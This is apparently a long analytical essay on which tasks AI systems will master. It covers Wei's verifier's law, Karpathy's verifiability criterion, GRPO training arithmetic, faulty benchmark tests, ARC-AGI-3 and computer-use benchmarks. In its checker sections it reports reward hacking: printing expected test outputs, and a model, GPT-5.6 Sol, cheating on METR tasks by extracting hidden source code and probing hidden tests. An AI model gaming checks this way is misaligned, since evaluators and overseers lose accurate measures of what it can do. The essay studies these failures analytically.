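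### When the input does not settle the answer

More computing power cannot supply information that the input lacks. A one-time pad encrypts a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, using a new random amount for each letter. The sender and receiver share the list of shifts and use it only once.

Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts KWM. The message was YES if the shifts were 12, 18 and 20, and NAY if they were 23, 22 and 14. Every other three-letter message also has its own set of shifts, and all sets are equally likely, so the intercepted letters reveal only the message's length. With the 128-bit key, the eavesdropper could recognize the right answer but lacked the time to find it. Here, even unlimited time would not help, because the eavesdropper could not tell a right guess from a wrong one.

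Long-range weather forecasts have a milder version of this problem. Whether it will rain in Paris at noon three months from now is a precise question, and anyone can check the answer on the day. But small errors in today's measurements grow as the forecast runs forward. If they doubled every two days, halving the initial error would extend the useful forecast by only two days. Meteorologists generally put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at around two weeks. Wei's verifier's rule covers only solvable tasks, so it excludes such cases.

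### Do people escape these limits?

A defender of the claim can fairly reply that people can't do these things either. Nobody can read a message encrypted with a one-time pad without the key, and nobody has a method that solves every case of the halting problem. Turing based his machines on a person calculating with pencil and paper. Such a person can take in only a few symbols at a glance. Turing pointed out that we can't tell 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999 without counting. The person also has a limited number of distinguishable states of mind and changes the page one small step at a time. A machine can carry out each step, so it can do any calculation that a person can do by following a fixed procedure.

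The defender can therefore restrict the claim to digital tasks that people do. If mastery means matching skilled people, the definition already largely imposes this restriction, since a program that matched the best programmers at judging whether code halts would count as having mastered that task. But under the restricted claim, digital form alone no longer guarantees success. The defender also has to assume that some program could do whatever people do with symbols.

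The philosopher J. R. Lucas denied that assumption in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later made a similar argument. Lucas argued that for any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, Gödel's method produces a statement that the machine cannot prove but that we can see to be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that if he was right, no machine could have all the cognitive abilities of a human, even in principle.

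The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a wide consensus that the argument fails. The usual objection, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, is that Gödel's statement is true only if the system is consistent. A person would have to see that the system is consistent before seeing that the statement is true, and people can't always do that. For example, in 1932 the logician Alonzo Church suggested that Gödel's results would not apply to a system of his own, which other logicians later proved inconsistent. Also, an AI system, like a mathematician, doesn't have to stick to one set of axioms.

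Gödel himself argued more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about integer equations are absolutely unsolvable. He believed that the mind surpasses machines but recognized that his theorems alone did not prove it.

### The brain as a computer

The best-known argument that a program could do whatever people do with symbols is that a computer could simulate the human brain. A translator, for example, reads one text and writes another, and the work in between happens in the brain, which is a physical system. If a computer can simulate any physical system closely enough, it could simulate the translator's brain reading the text and producing the translation. That simulation would be a program that translates as well as the translator.

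The claim that a computer can simulate any physical system is an assumption, and anyone who accepts Penrose's conclusion must reject it for the brain. This assumption is stronger than the Church–Turing thesis, which equates what an algorithm, in the informal sense, can compute with what a Turing machine can compute. Nesterov knows of no seriously proposed counterexample to that thesis. Some authors have imagined a computer that falls into a black hole and completes infinitely many steps in a finite time, but he doubts that anyone thinks this is physically feasible. The absence of a counterexample is some evidence that brains are computable, though not proof.

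Tiny errors can ruin a weather forecast, and they would probably also ruin a brain simulation meant to predict one translator's exact words next month. But mastery only requires a simulation that translates well, just as a weather simulation can produce realistic storms without predicting the date of the next one. Real brains also work despite constant small disturbances, so their skills are unlikely to depend on perfect precision.

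I find no date in this argument, and neither can a forecaster.

The argument shows at most that a suitable program exists. It doesn't show how to find that program, how much computing it needs, or how to record a brain in enough detail. A simpler program that works differently might do the same task, as Deep Blue did in chess, so even an exact estimate of the computing needed to simulate a brain would not show when machines will master the task.

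The argument doesn't show which tasks machines will master first either. It applies equally to proving theorems, translating Tlingit and marking essays, because people do all of them with their brains. Physical tasks are no different. A computer could also record the nerve signals that pass between a bricklayer's brain, eyes and hands, so the same reasoning implies that a program could lay bricks if engineers gave it a good enough robot body.

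## Why might ease of checking matter more than being digital?

A computer can record any number of attempts at a digital task, but the recordings don't show which attempts were good. A system that learns by practising has to find that out repeatedly. Some AI researchers therefore think the best clue to what AI will master is how easily a program or a person can check the results.

### Wei's verifier's law

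*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, July 2025), the best-known version of this idea, begins with the observation that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works, though not whether it is secure.

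From this he derives the verifier's law, also called the verifier's rule. Its first part is about training, which he expects to get easier as checking gets easier. Its second part is the prediction already mentioned, that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Five properties make a task easy to verify:

1. **Objective truth.** Everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
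2. **Speed.** Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. **Scale.** A checker can handle many solutions at once.
4. **Low noise.** The verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. **Continuous reward.** The checker can rank solutions from better to worse, and not just pass or fail them.

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons with sides of length 1. This problem has all five properties, because a program can confirm that the small hexagons fit without overlapping and then measure the large one. Deciding whether a new diet is healthy has almost none of them, because it takes years to find out what a diet does to people, even though anyone can invent one in a moment.

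People can also make a task easier to check. An answer key makes a competition mathematics problem trivial to mark, and good tests make a programming problem easy to mark. Wei's law therefore has an advantage over digital form in forecasting when AI will master a task, because a task can become easier to check in a particular year, when somebody builds a checker for it.

Wei still counted digital form as a factor. In a talk at Stanford later in 2025, he gave rules of thumb for where AI will improve fastest. Founder Collective lists five: whether the task is digital, whether it is easy for humans, whether AI can get past human limitations at it, whether data is plentiful, and whether there is a single objective measure of success. Another summary of the talk, *AI in 2025*, lists only digital form, ease for humans and data. It also reports Wei's forecasts that AI could automate AI research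 by 2027, while plumbing and hairdressing would probably stay very hard for it.

Founder Collective argues that all five questions are about whether developers can get fast, reliable feedback. That explains why digital form matters, since digital attempts are quicker to make and score. It explains Wei's example of Tlingit less well. A fluent speaker could probably judge a short Tlingit translation about as fast as a French speaker could judge a French one. Fluent speakers are scarce, but so are Tlingit texts, and a shortage of texts is a different problem from difficulty in checking. Wei seems to have distinguished the two. According to *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, he said that AI improves faster at tasks with abundant data, but that a single clear measure of success can make up for missing data, because a system can then generate its own attempts and learn from their scores.

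### Karpathy's criterion

Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, arrives at a similar rule by way of the history of software. In the 1980s, he writes, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a task was whether someone could specify the procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. This is close to the routine-task rule of Autor and colleagues. Developers now specify a goal instead, and training searches for a program that meets it. What matters, then, is how well an AI system can practise the task. Karpathy's conditions for practice are that the environment is:

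- *resettable*, so that the system can start a new attempt;
- *efficient*, so that it can make many attempts;
- *rewardable*, so that some automatic process can score each attempt.

Digital form helps a lot with the first two conditions. A program can easily restart a chess game or throw away a draft essay, and it can run thousands of attempts side by side. But digital form doesn't supply the score. A model could write a thousand essays overnight, but no program could reliably pick out the best one. Even resetting can fail when a digital task involves other people. A salesperson who sends a clumsy email can't try again on the same customer as if nothing had happened.

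Karpathy's list of verifiable tasks includes "amount of time spent watching videos" alongside mathematics and code. A program can measure viewing time exactly and learn to increase it, but people may not be better off for watching more. AI can therefore master a task as it is measured without producing the result people wanted.

For tasks that no program can score, Karpathy thinks AI has to rely on imitation, which he considers weaker, or on skills that happen to carry over from other training.

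### How a checker trains a model

A common method of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it to train a mathematics model, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) recounts. One round of training goes like this:

1. The developer gives the model a problem that has a checker, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer.
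2. The model writes a group of attempts, often eight or sixteen. They differ because the model chooses each fragment of text partly at random.
3. The checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. The result is the attempt's *advantage*.
5. The algorithm shifts the model's adjustable numbers so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative one become less likely. Extra terms keep the model from changing too much at once.

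The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Rᵢ is its reward, μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ from one another. When k of G attempts are right, μ = k/G and σ = √(k(G − k))/G.

If 2 of 8 attempts pass, μ is 0.25 and σ is √12/8, or about 0.433. Each right attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. Because right attempts are rarer here, each gets a stronger push upwards than each wrong one gets downwards.

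If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the computing time it used. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the size of the update from one problem is σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, multiplied by a term for how the right attempts differ from the wrong ones. With pass/fail rewards, σ is largest when half the attempts pass, so other things being equal, a model learns most from a problem it gets right half the time.

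| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Groups of attempts that are all right or all wrong provide no training signal, and they are common. Bay and Yearick calculate that they would make up 44 percent of groups of eight for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates. For a problem that the model solves 1 percent of the time, all eight attempts fail in about 92 percent of groups. Larger groups help but require more computation. Getting 95 percent of the update that an extremely large group would give takes 11 attempts for a problem the model solves half the time, and 69 for one it solves 5 percent of the time.

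So even with a perfect checker, a model can't learn to do something far beyond its present ability. Finding the 128-bit encryption key is the extreme case, since every guess in every group would fail. For ordinary tasks, the model needs enough ability from pretraining to get its first few successes.

The algorithm applies an attempt's advantage to all of its text, including any bad steps. If a model reasons badly but still gets the right number, training with a checker that tests only the number will reinforce the bad reasoning too.

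The model needs the answer key only during training. Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* contrasts this with searching for the solution to a single problem that has its own checker, such as code that must pass a given set of tests. In that kind of search, the checker is always available and only the one solution matters. A developer who trains with answer keys hopes the skill will carry over to new problems that have no key. "Easy to check" can therefore mean that people can check the practice problems, even if nobody can easily check the finished model's answers.

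### What a leaky checker does

Checkers make mistakes, and on hard tasks even a small error rate matters a lot. Suppose that 1 percent of a model's attempts are right, and that the checker passes every right attempt but also 5 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts:

- 100 are right, and all of them pass.
- 9,900 are wrong, and 495 of them pass.
- The checker therefore accepts 595 attempts, of which 100, or about 17 percent, are right.

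The same checker would give much better results on an easier task. If half of the attempts were right, it would accept 5,000 right ones and 250 wrong ones, so about 95 percent of the accepted attempts would be right. To reach even 90 percent on the hard task, the checker could accept only about one in every 900 wrong attempts.

How much harm this does depends on why the wrong attempts pass. If they pass by luck, training can still push the model toward right attempts, because those always pass and any given kind of wrong attempt passes only one time in twenty. It's much worse if one trick passes every time. A program might print the expected test results without computing anything. This earns the same reward as a real solution, and in the example above the model would produce about five such attempts for every right one, so training would mostly teach the trick.

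Checkers can also reject correct answers. If only 1 percent of attempts are correct, each one that the checker rejects is a serious loss.

### Is checking really easier than doing?

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, but Wei himself gives exceptions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and reading someone else's data-processing code closely enough to trust it can take as long as writing new code. Kim points out that competition mathematics is easy to mark only with the answer key. Without it, checking a bare final answer is nearly as hard as solving the problem, because the checker would have to work out the derivation.

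Checking a piece of work can even be harder than producing it. It is easy to write a program that stops, but no program can decide for every program whether it stops. Similarly, an engineer can usually confirm a reported security hole in a piece of software, but to confirm that there are no holes, the engineer has to consider every possible way in.

A customer can sometimes avoid this problem by accepting only work that is easy to check, such as a program simple enough that it obviously stops. This is sensible, but it changes the task, because an AI system that writes only obviously safe programs hasn't mastered all of programming.

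### Faulty tests in programming

Programming looks like an ideal case for Wei's law, because a computer can run the code and check whether it passes the tests. One of the most widely used measures of AI programming has been SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems taken from open-source projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before programmers fixed it. Its changes must pass hidden tests of the repair without breaking anything that worked before.

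OpenAI made this set in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and discarding the poor ones. Even so, the tests turned out to be bad. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not consistently solved in 64 tries. At least six engineers looked at each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of them:

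- In 35.5 percent, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for.
- The other 5.1 percent had various other faults.

The 59.4 percent applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because its model struggled with them. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full set. The best systems scored 80.9 percent at the time, so a large share of their apparent failures may have been marking errors.

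OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. It recommended that developers switch to a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the newer set's problems are broken too. Some of the newer set's tests are too lenient, so incomplete repairs pass. This was the main fault in 9.4 percent of the problems according to human reviewers, and in 4.1 percent according to an automated review.

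The best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the problems are broken, a system that scores 80.3 percent must have passed some of them. It may have guessed unstated requirements or got incomplete work past a weak test, and the score alone doesn't show which.

These audits concern tests that people use to compare finished models, but developers also use this kind of test to train models on programming problems. The audits also show how much work a good checker takes. Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, draws on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents that contributors spent thousands of hours writing and reviewing. He writes that people often build the checker around their own solution, so it fails other solutions that are just as good. He suggests a demanding standard: if two experts each wrote a checker from the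 task description alone, any solution that passed one should pass the other.

Models can also exploit the checker. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In other work, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

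The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Its standard method is to count cheating as failure. This seems the most sensible way to measure what the model can do without cheating, but it only works when METR detects the cheating.

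Wei's law requires low noise, so he can reply that these tasks were never as easy to check as people thought. AI has also become much better at programming despite the faulty tests, so checkers evidently don't have to be perfect. The more serious difficulty is that ease of checking may change as models improve. A test that works well for a weak model can fail for a stronger one that is better at finding its gaps, and developers then have to build a better checker to keep the task as easy to check as it was.

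### Skills that came without a cheap checker

Translation suggests that AI can become good at a task without a quick and reliable way to check its work. A sentence usually has several good translations, so a program that compares a new translation with a reference can mark down a good one for using different words. Yet Founder Collective counts translation between the fifty or so most common languages as solved. Models learned to translate mainly by imitating enormous amounts of text.

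The method fails when there isn't enough text. WHYY's *How some endangered language speakers get creative with AI for preservation efforts* describes how Coleman, a computer scientist and member of the Big Pine Paiute Tribe, found an archive of the Paiute language that was enough for him to learn it but not enough to train a language model. French and Paiute are equally digitizable, and a fluent speaker can check a translation in either, so in translation the supply of examples seems to matter more than digital form or ease of checking.

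Persuasion is an even harder case for the law. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. For comparison, others had a neutral chat instead. The AI systems were general-purpose models prompted to persuade people by giving them information.

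AI moved people's ratings 8.2 points further than ordinary recruits did, and 5.6 points further than the best performers from a persuasion tournament. The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. AI beat them by 4.6 points, even though they chose the topics, each did about eight hours of paid research and could win a £1,000 prize. In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

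Persuasion can be measured, but it is poorly suited to automatic practice. A typical conversation took 14 minutes, one person's change of rating is a noisy signal, and a person who has heard the arguments can't be tested afresh. Some of the skill may come from training that rewards answers people like, though outsiders can't see everything that developers train on. It is unlikely to come from millions of quick, exact checks of whether somebody changed their mind.

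In the experiments, the AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. On this evidence, AI wins largely by supplying more information faster, which it can do because the whole exchange is text. This supports the view that digital form matters, and the result might not carry over to face-to-face conversation.

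Neither case refutes the second part of Wei's law, because he claims only that AI will solve the tasks that are easy to check, not that it will solve no others. But both cases count against using the law to identify tasks that AI won't master. AI can learn a task from abundant examples without a good checker, or with a good checker and few examples if the model sometimes succeeds.

### Rewards for tasks without an exact check

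Developers can train another model to judge answers on hard-to-check tasks, rather than rely only on imitation. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they would prefer. It then scores far more answers than people could read. Kim calls this a practical necessity because human checking is expensive.

Developers can also ask a language model to grade answers against a rubric, a list of specific requirements. For a letter of complaint, the rubric might require that the letter state what went wrong, give the date and request a definite remedy. Each of these is easier to judge than whether the letter is "good". But someone has to choose the requirements, and a letter can meet all of them and still be unsuitable for its reader.

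Kim suggests giving the grader information that the model in training doesn't have, such as an expert's solution. The grader then only has to compare two solutions, which is much easier than judging one from scratch. The expert's solution serves as a looser kind of answer key, and this approach doesn't help when no expert has solved the problem.

Model graders were still unreliable in July 2026, at least on difficult technical tasks. Bercovich reports that they miss some faults and sometimes flag things that are fine. One flagged a task's instructions as insufficient because a test assumed that a person was less than three metres tall. He concludes that a human still has to read through the AI system's work. Such a grader could work well enough on easy tasks but badly on hard ones, for the same reason as the leaky checker above. If the grader and the model being trained share a blind spot,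 further training can also make the model better at exploiting it.

### Who checks the finished work?

Checking matters again after training, when somebody has to decide whether to rely on what the model produces. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around this. They treat the cost of automating a task separately from the cost to humans of verifying the result, and expect the first to fall much faster, since human time and attention are limited. Comparing the two costs gives four zones:

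| | People can afford to check the output | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues expect the "runaway risk zone", the set of tasks that are cheap to automate but expensive to check, to grow. They expect this because firms gain from using AI even where nobody can properly check its work, and other people bear part of the damage when it goes wrong. They also warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence when both systems have the same blind spots.

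Founder Collective predicts that the jobs that last will be those where checking is expensive, because a human has to stay involved. But under Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm may just stop checking. Their argument is theoretical, and how many tasks fall into each zone is an empirical question. Still, it shows that firms may hand hard-to-check tasks to AI anyway, without anyone knowing whether AI has mastered them.

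### Is the law circular?

Wei's law would predict nothing if its defenders could explain every outcome after the fact, and that could easily happen. When AI fails at a task, a defender can say that the task was impossible or wasn't really easy to verify. Finding the encryption key meets the criteria of objective truth, speed, scale and low noise, but no practical method exists, so the defender calls the task impossible. AI is improving slowly at Tlingit translation, so the defender says it must be hard to verify. Either reply may be correct, but if the defender chooses it only after seeing the result, no failure can count against the law.

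This objection isn't fatal, because people can measure most of the five properties in advance. They can time a check and work out its cost. They can also have two checkers mark the same attempts and count how often they disagree, or plant wrong answers and count how many pass. Planting wrong answers in SWE-bench Pro would have revealed its lenient tests before the scores went up.

Whether a task is "possible to solve" is harder to establish in advance. Work that skilled people already do is clearly possible, so the law gives firm predictions about it. For an open problem in mathematics, often nobody knows until someone solves it. Wei's deadline of a few years at least limits how long a defender of the law can wait for a solution. The first part of the law is vaguer, because Wei says that ease of training is "proportional" to verifiability but gives no unit for either.

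Wei's evidence can't show that AI does worse on hard-to-check tasks, because it includes very few of them. Nearly all the popular benchmarks have been easy to check, and Wei thinks that others would struggle to become popular. A fair test would include tasks that are slow and expensive to mark, and the people running it would rate how checkable each task is before seeing the scores.

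## Which task properties match the measured results of AI systems?

If AI does well at one fully digital task and badly at another, digital form can't explain the difference. Comparing such tasks is therefore a good way to look for other properties that matter, such as having answers that are easy to check, plenty of examples or few steps. But real tasks seldom differ in only one property, and testers rarely run the same model on all of them.

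### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests that are easy for people and hard for AI. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", so general knowledge gives little help.

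In other respects the games look well suited to AI, and they easily meet Karpathy's three conditions. They are formally digitizable, because a program runs them and applies exact rules. The program also detects immediately when a player completes a level. Its designers aimed for at least 1,000 frames a second, so practice would be fast and take little computing power.

To set a human baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. About 500 people took part, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, so a typical person might not solve them all.

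The scoring rewards learning with few actions. For each level that an AI system completes, the basic formula is

score = (h / a)²

where h is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level, and a is the number the AI system took. A system that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating people.

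When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent, so exact rules and a perfect checker were not enough for it to do well. A likely reason is that a checker helps a model learn a task only if someone trains the model on that task or a similar one. The foundation kept 110 of the 135 games private and designed them to be unlike the public ones.

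By the foundation's own rule, reasoning models can automate any domain if the underlying model knows enough about it and the domain gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. ARC-AGI-3 gives exact feedback, but its designers tried to make knowledge useless.

Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better. How much better depends on the *harness*, the program that shows the model each turn of the game and passes on its earlier work. In the foundation's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations.

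| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol scored 7.8 percent in the Standard harness. Astra's comparable score is 62.7 percent, not the 99.9 percent that many people compared with Sol's, but the rise is still very large. In the Provider Adapter harness, at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

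The games stayed just as digital while the results changed, as chess did between 1957 and 1997. They also stayed just as easy to check, so neither property can explain when the results improved.

Astra's score also fits the foundation's rule poorly, because the model did well where knowledge wasn't supposed to help. It may have become better at learning unfamiliar tasks, or OpenAI may have trained it on many similar games, which outsiders can't check. The foundation suspects that something like this training happened with its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in those puzzles even though the testers' prompt never mentioned colours. ARC Prize accepts Astra's result as meaningful progress towards generalization, but stresses that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

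Researchers also disagree about why earlier models failed. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception rather than planning. The foundation had argued that perception wasn't the obstacle, since Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game when researchers gave it a hand-built strategy. If perception does matter, two equally digital versions of the same puzzle could differ a lot in difficulty because they encode the picture differently.

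### Long jobs on a computer

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests more ordinary work. An *agent*, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, operates a virtual computer by clicking, typing and dragging. The benchmark's 108 professional tasks often involve several applications and take a person a median of about 1.6 hours each, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). Some tasks require information or permission from a user, who is played by a language model. An automatic evaluator scores the final result.

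Each task receives a score from 0 to 1. *Partial completion* is the average of these scores, while *full completion* counts only tasks that score exactly 1. An agent that scored 0.9 on every task would get 90 percent on partial completion and zero on full completion.

In June 2026, a leading agent fully completed 20.6 percent of the tasks. In August, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported 21.2 percent full completion and 53.3 percent partial completion for its largest model, Qwen-CUA-Max. That may no longer be the best score, since OpenAI has advertised Astra as the world's best computer use model. Scores from different papers may also not be directly comparable, because some, such as *RSIAgent* (2026), report results on only 82 of the 108 tasks.

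The gap between 21 and 53 percent suggests that the agent can do much of the work but rarely completes a whole task without a mistake. Qwen-CUA-Max took an average of 231 actions per task. If every action had to be right and mistakes were independent, an agent that got 99.3 percent of its actions right would finish a task with probability 0.993²³¹, or about 20 percent. This is only a rough illustration, because real agents can undo some mistakes, but it shows how a long task can be hard even when each step is easy.

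*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists the kinds of failure that the OSWorld 2.0 team analysed: problems with tracking constraints, handling information found along the way, dealing with hidden parts of the computer's state, and verifying the work. Verification matters for Wei's law because the agent can't consult the benchmark's automatic checker during the task. An agent that saves a wrong figure in a spreadsheet has to notice the error itself, perhaps a hundred actions later.

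AI hadn't mastered OSWorld 2.0 by August 2026, even though it is a digital task with an automatic checker. This doesn't refute Wei's law, which allows a few years for mastery, but it suggests that the number of dependent steps is also a relevant property.

### Work that people have to judge

Some tests use human judges because no program could score the result. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. At release, the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5 percent of the projects. The projects are also long and varied, so the difficulty of checking them is not the only possible explanation for the low score. Much stronger agents have come out since, so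 the figure is now mainly a baseline for measuring progress.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results.

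All of this work was digital. The agents succeeded at the part where running the code quickly shows whether it works, and failed at the part that needs an expert's judgement. Wei's law would predict this. But this evidence comes from only two papers, and authors may prefer answers that resemble their own. Models have also seen far more examples of working code than of researchers choosing between promising ideas, so a shortage of examples would explain the result about as well as Wei's law does.

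METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the software tasks behind its measurements as "cleaner" than most paid work, because they are self-contained, have clear goals and can be scored automatically. In METR's original March 2025 study, agents did worse on messier tasks. Later work by METR found that agents performed substantially worse when their work was scored as a whole instead of by algorithm. Both findings concern older models, so the size of the drop may have changed.

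The second finding is useful because the scoring method changes while the kind of work stays much the same. It has two possible explanations. AI systems may be worse at qualities that tests miss, such as how easily other programmers can extend the code. Or judging the whole work may set a higher standard, which human programmers would also meet less often. To distinguish these, researchers would have to score skilled programmers' work both ways too and see whether the AI systems' scores fall more.

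A task can also be messy because the necessary information isn't written down. *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity* (Becker, 2025) discusses an audience member's recollection that LinkedIn had roughly 5,000 data tables with "impressions" in their names. An analyst counting page impressions has to know which table to trust. In another example, a field called `time_started` first held a date, then only a month, and later a number of seconds related to when something *finished*. An AI system can easily write the query, but it can't tell from the table when the field's meaning changed.

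This task arguably isn't fully digital yet, because some of what the analyst needs exists only in colleagues' heads. But defining digitizability this strictly makes it harder to judge, because most people would call counting page views in a database a digital task and would discover the missing information only when they tried to do it.

### Differences between fields and within them

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares results from nine existing benchmarks. In science questions, competition mathematics and programming, the best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. In tasks that required operating a computer through its screen or web pages, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. The figures are dated, since they cover models from the first half of 2025 and earlier, but the comparison is still useful because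 all these tasks are digital and testers can score them easily.

Inaccurate clicking may explain part of the gap. The paper that introduced the original OSWorld, a set of shorter computer tasks, traced 75 percent of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But METR doubts that clicking explains the poor results on WebArena, a test in which agents can read a web page's underlying structure instead of relying on a picture of it. According to Epoch AI, a research organization, people completed about 73 percent of the original OSWorld tasks, taking a median of 112 seconds, at a time when the best AI systems completed a little over 40 percent.

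Computer use was improving at about the same rate as the other fields, though, and METR put it about two years behind. A horizon 50 times shorter is between five and six doublings behind, so at four months per doubling, computer use would take nearly two years to reach the other fields' current level. On this evidence, AI systems may improve at the same rate on digital tasks that are easy to score, even when they start from different levels.

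The same AI system can succeed on one task and fail on another of similar length in the same field. METR reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These were mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR could score them automatically. Digital form, automatic scoring and length therefore can't explain most of the difference. Some more specific property of each task must matter, and none of the general criteria covers it.

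### Two indices of whole occupations

Benchmarks cover only a few kinds of work. Two recent indices cover most American occupations, but they rely on ratings of each task's properties rather than measured performance.

Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, ask how feasible it would be to train a model for each of 17,951 occupational tasks by reinforcement learning. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, does the rating. It first picks out tasks that need a body, such as laying stone, and these get a score of zero. They make up 43.9 percent of the tasks it rated. It then rates the others from 1 to 10 on eight properties:

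| Property | A high rating means | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can give a definite verdict | 5.2 |
| Simulability | A computer can cheaply imitate the setting | 5.6 |
| Observability | The relevant information is available in digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | Each case is much like the last | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | The task needs few decisions in a row | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Signals about performance are frequent and specific | 5.9 |
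| Tool access | Software can do the task without using a screen | 6.6 |
| Tangible output | The task leaves a product that somebody can grade | 6.6 |

The index for a task is

(average of the eight ratings − 1) / 9 × 100

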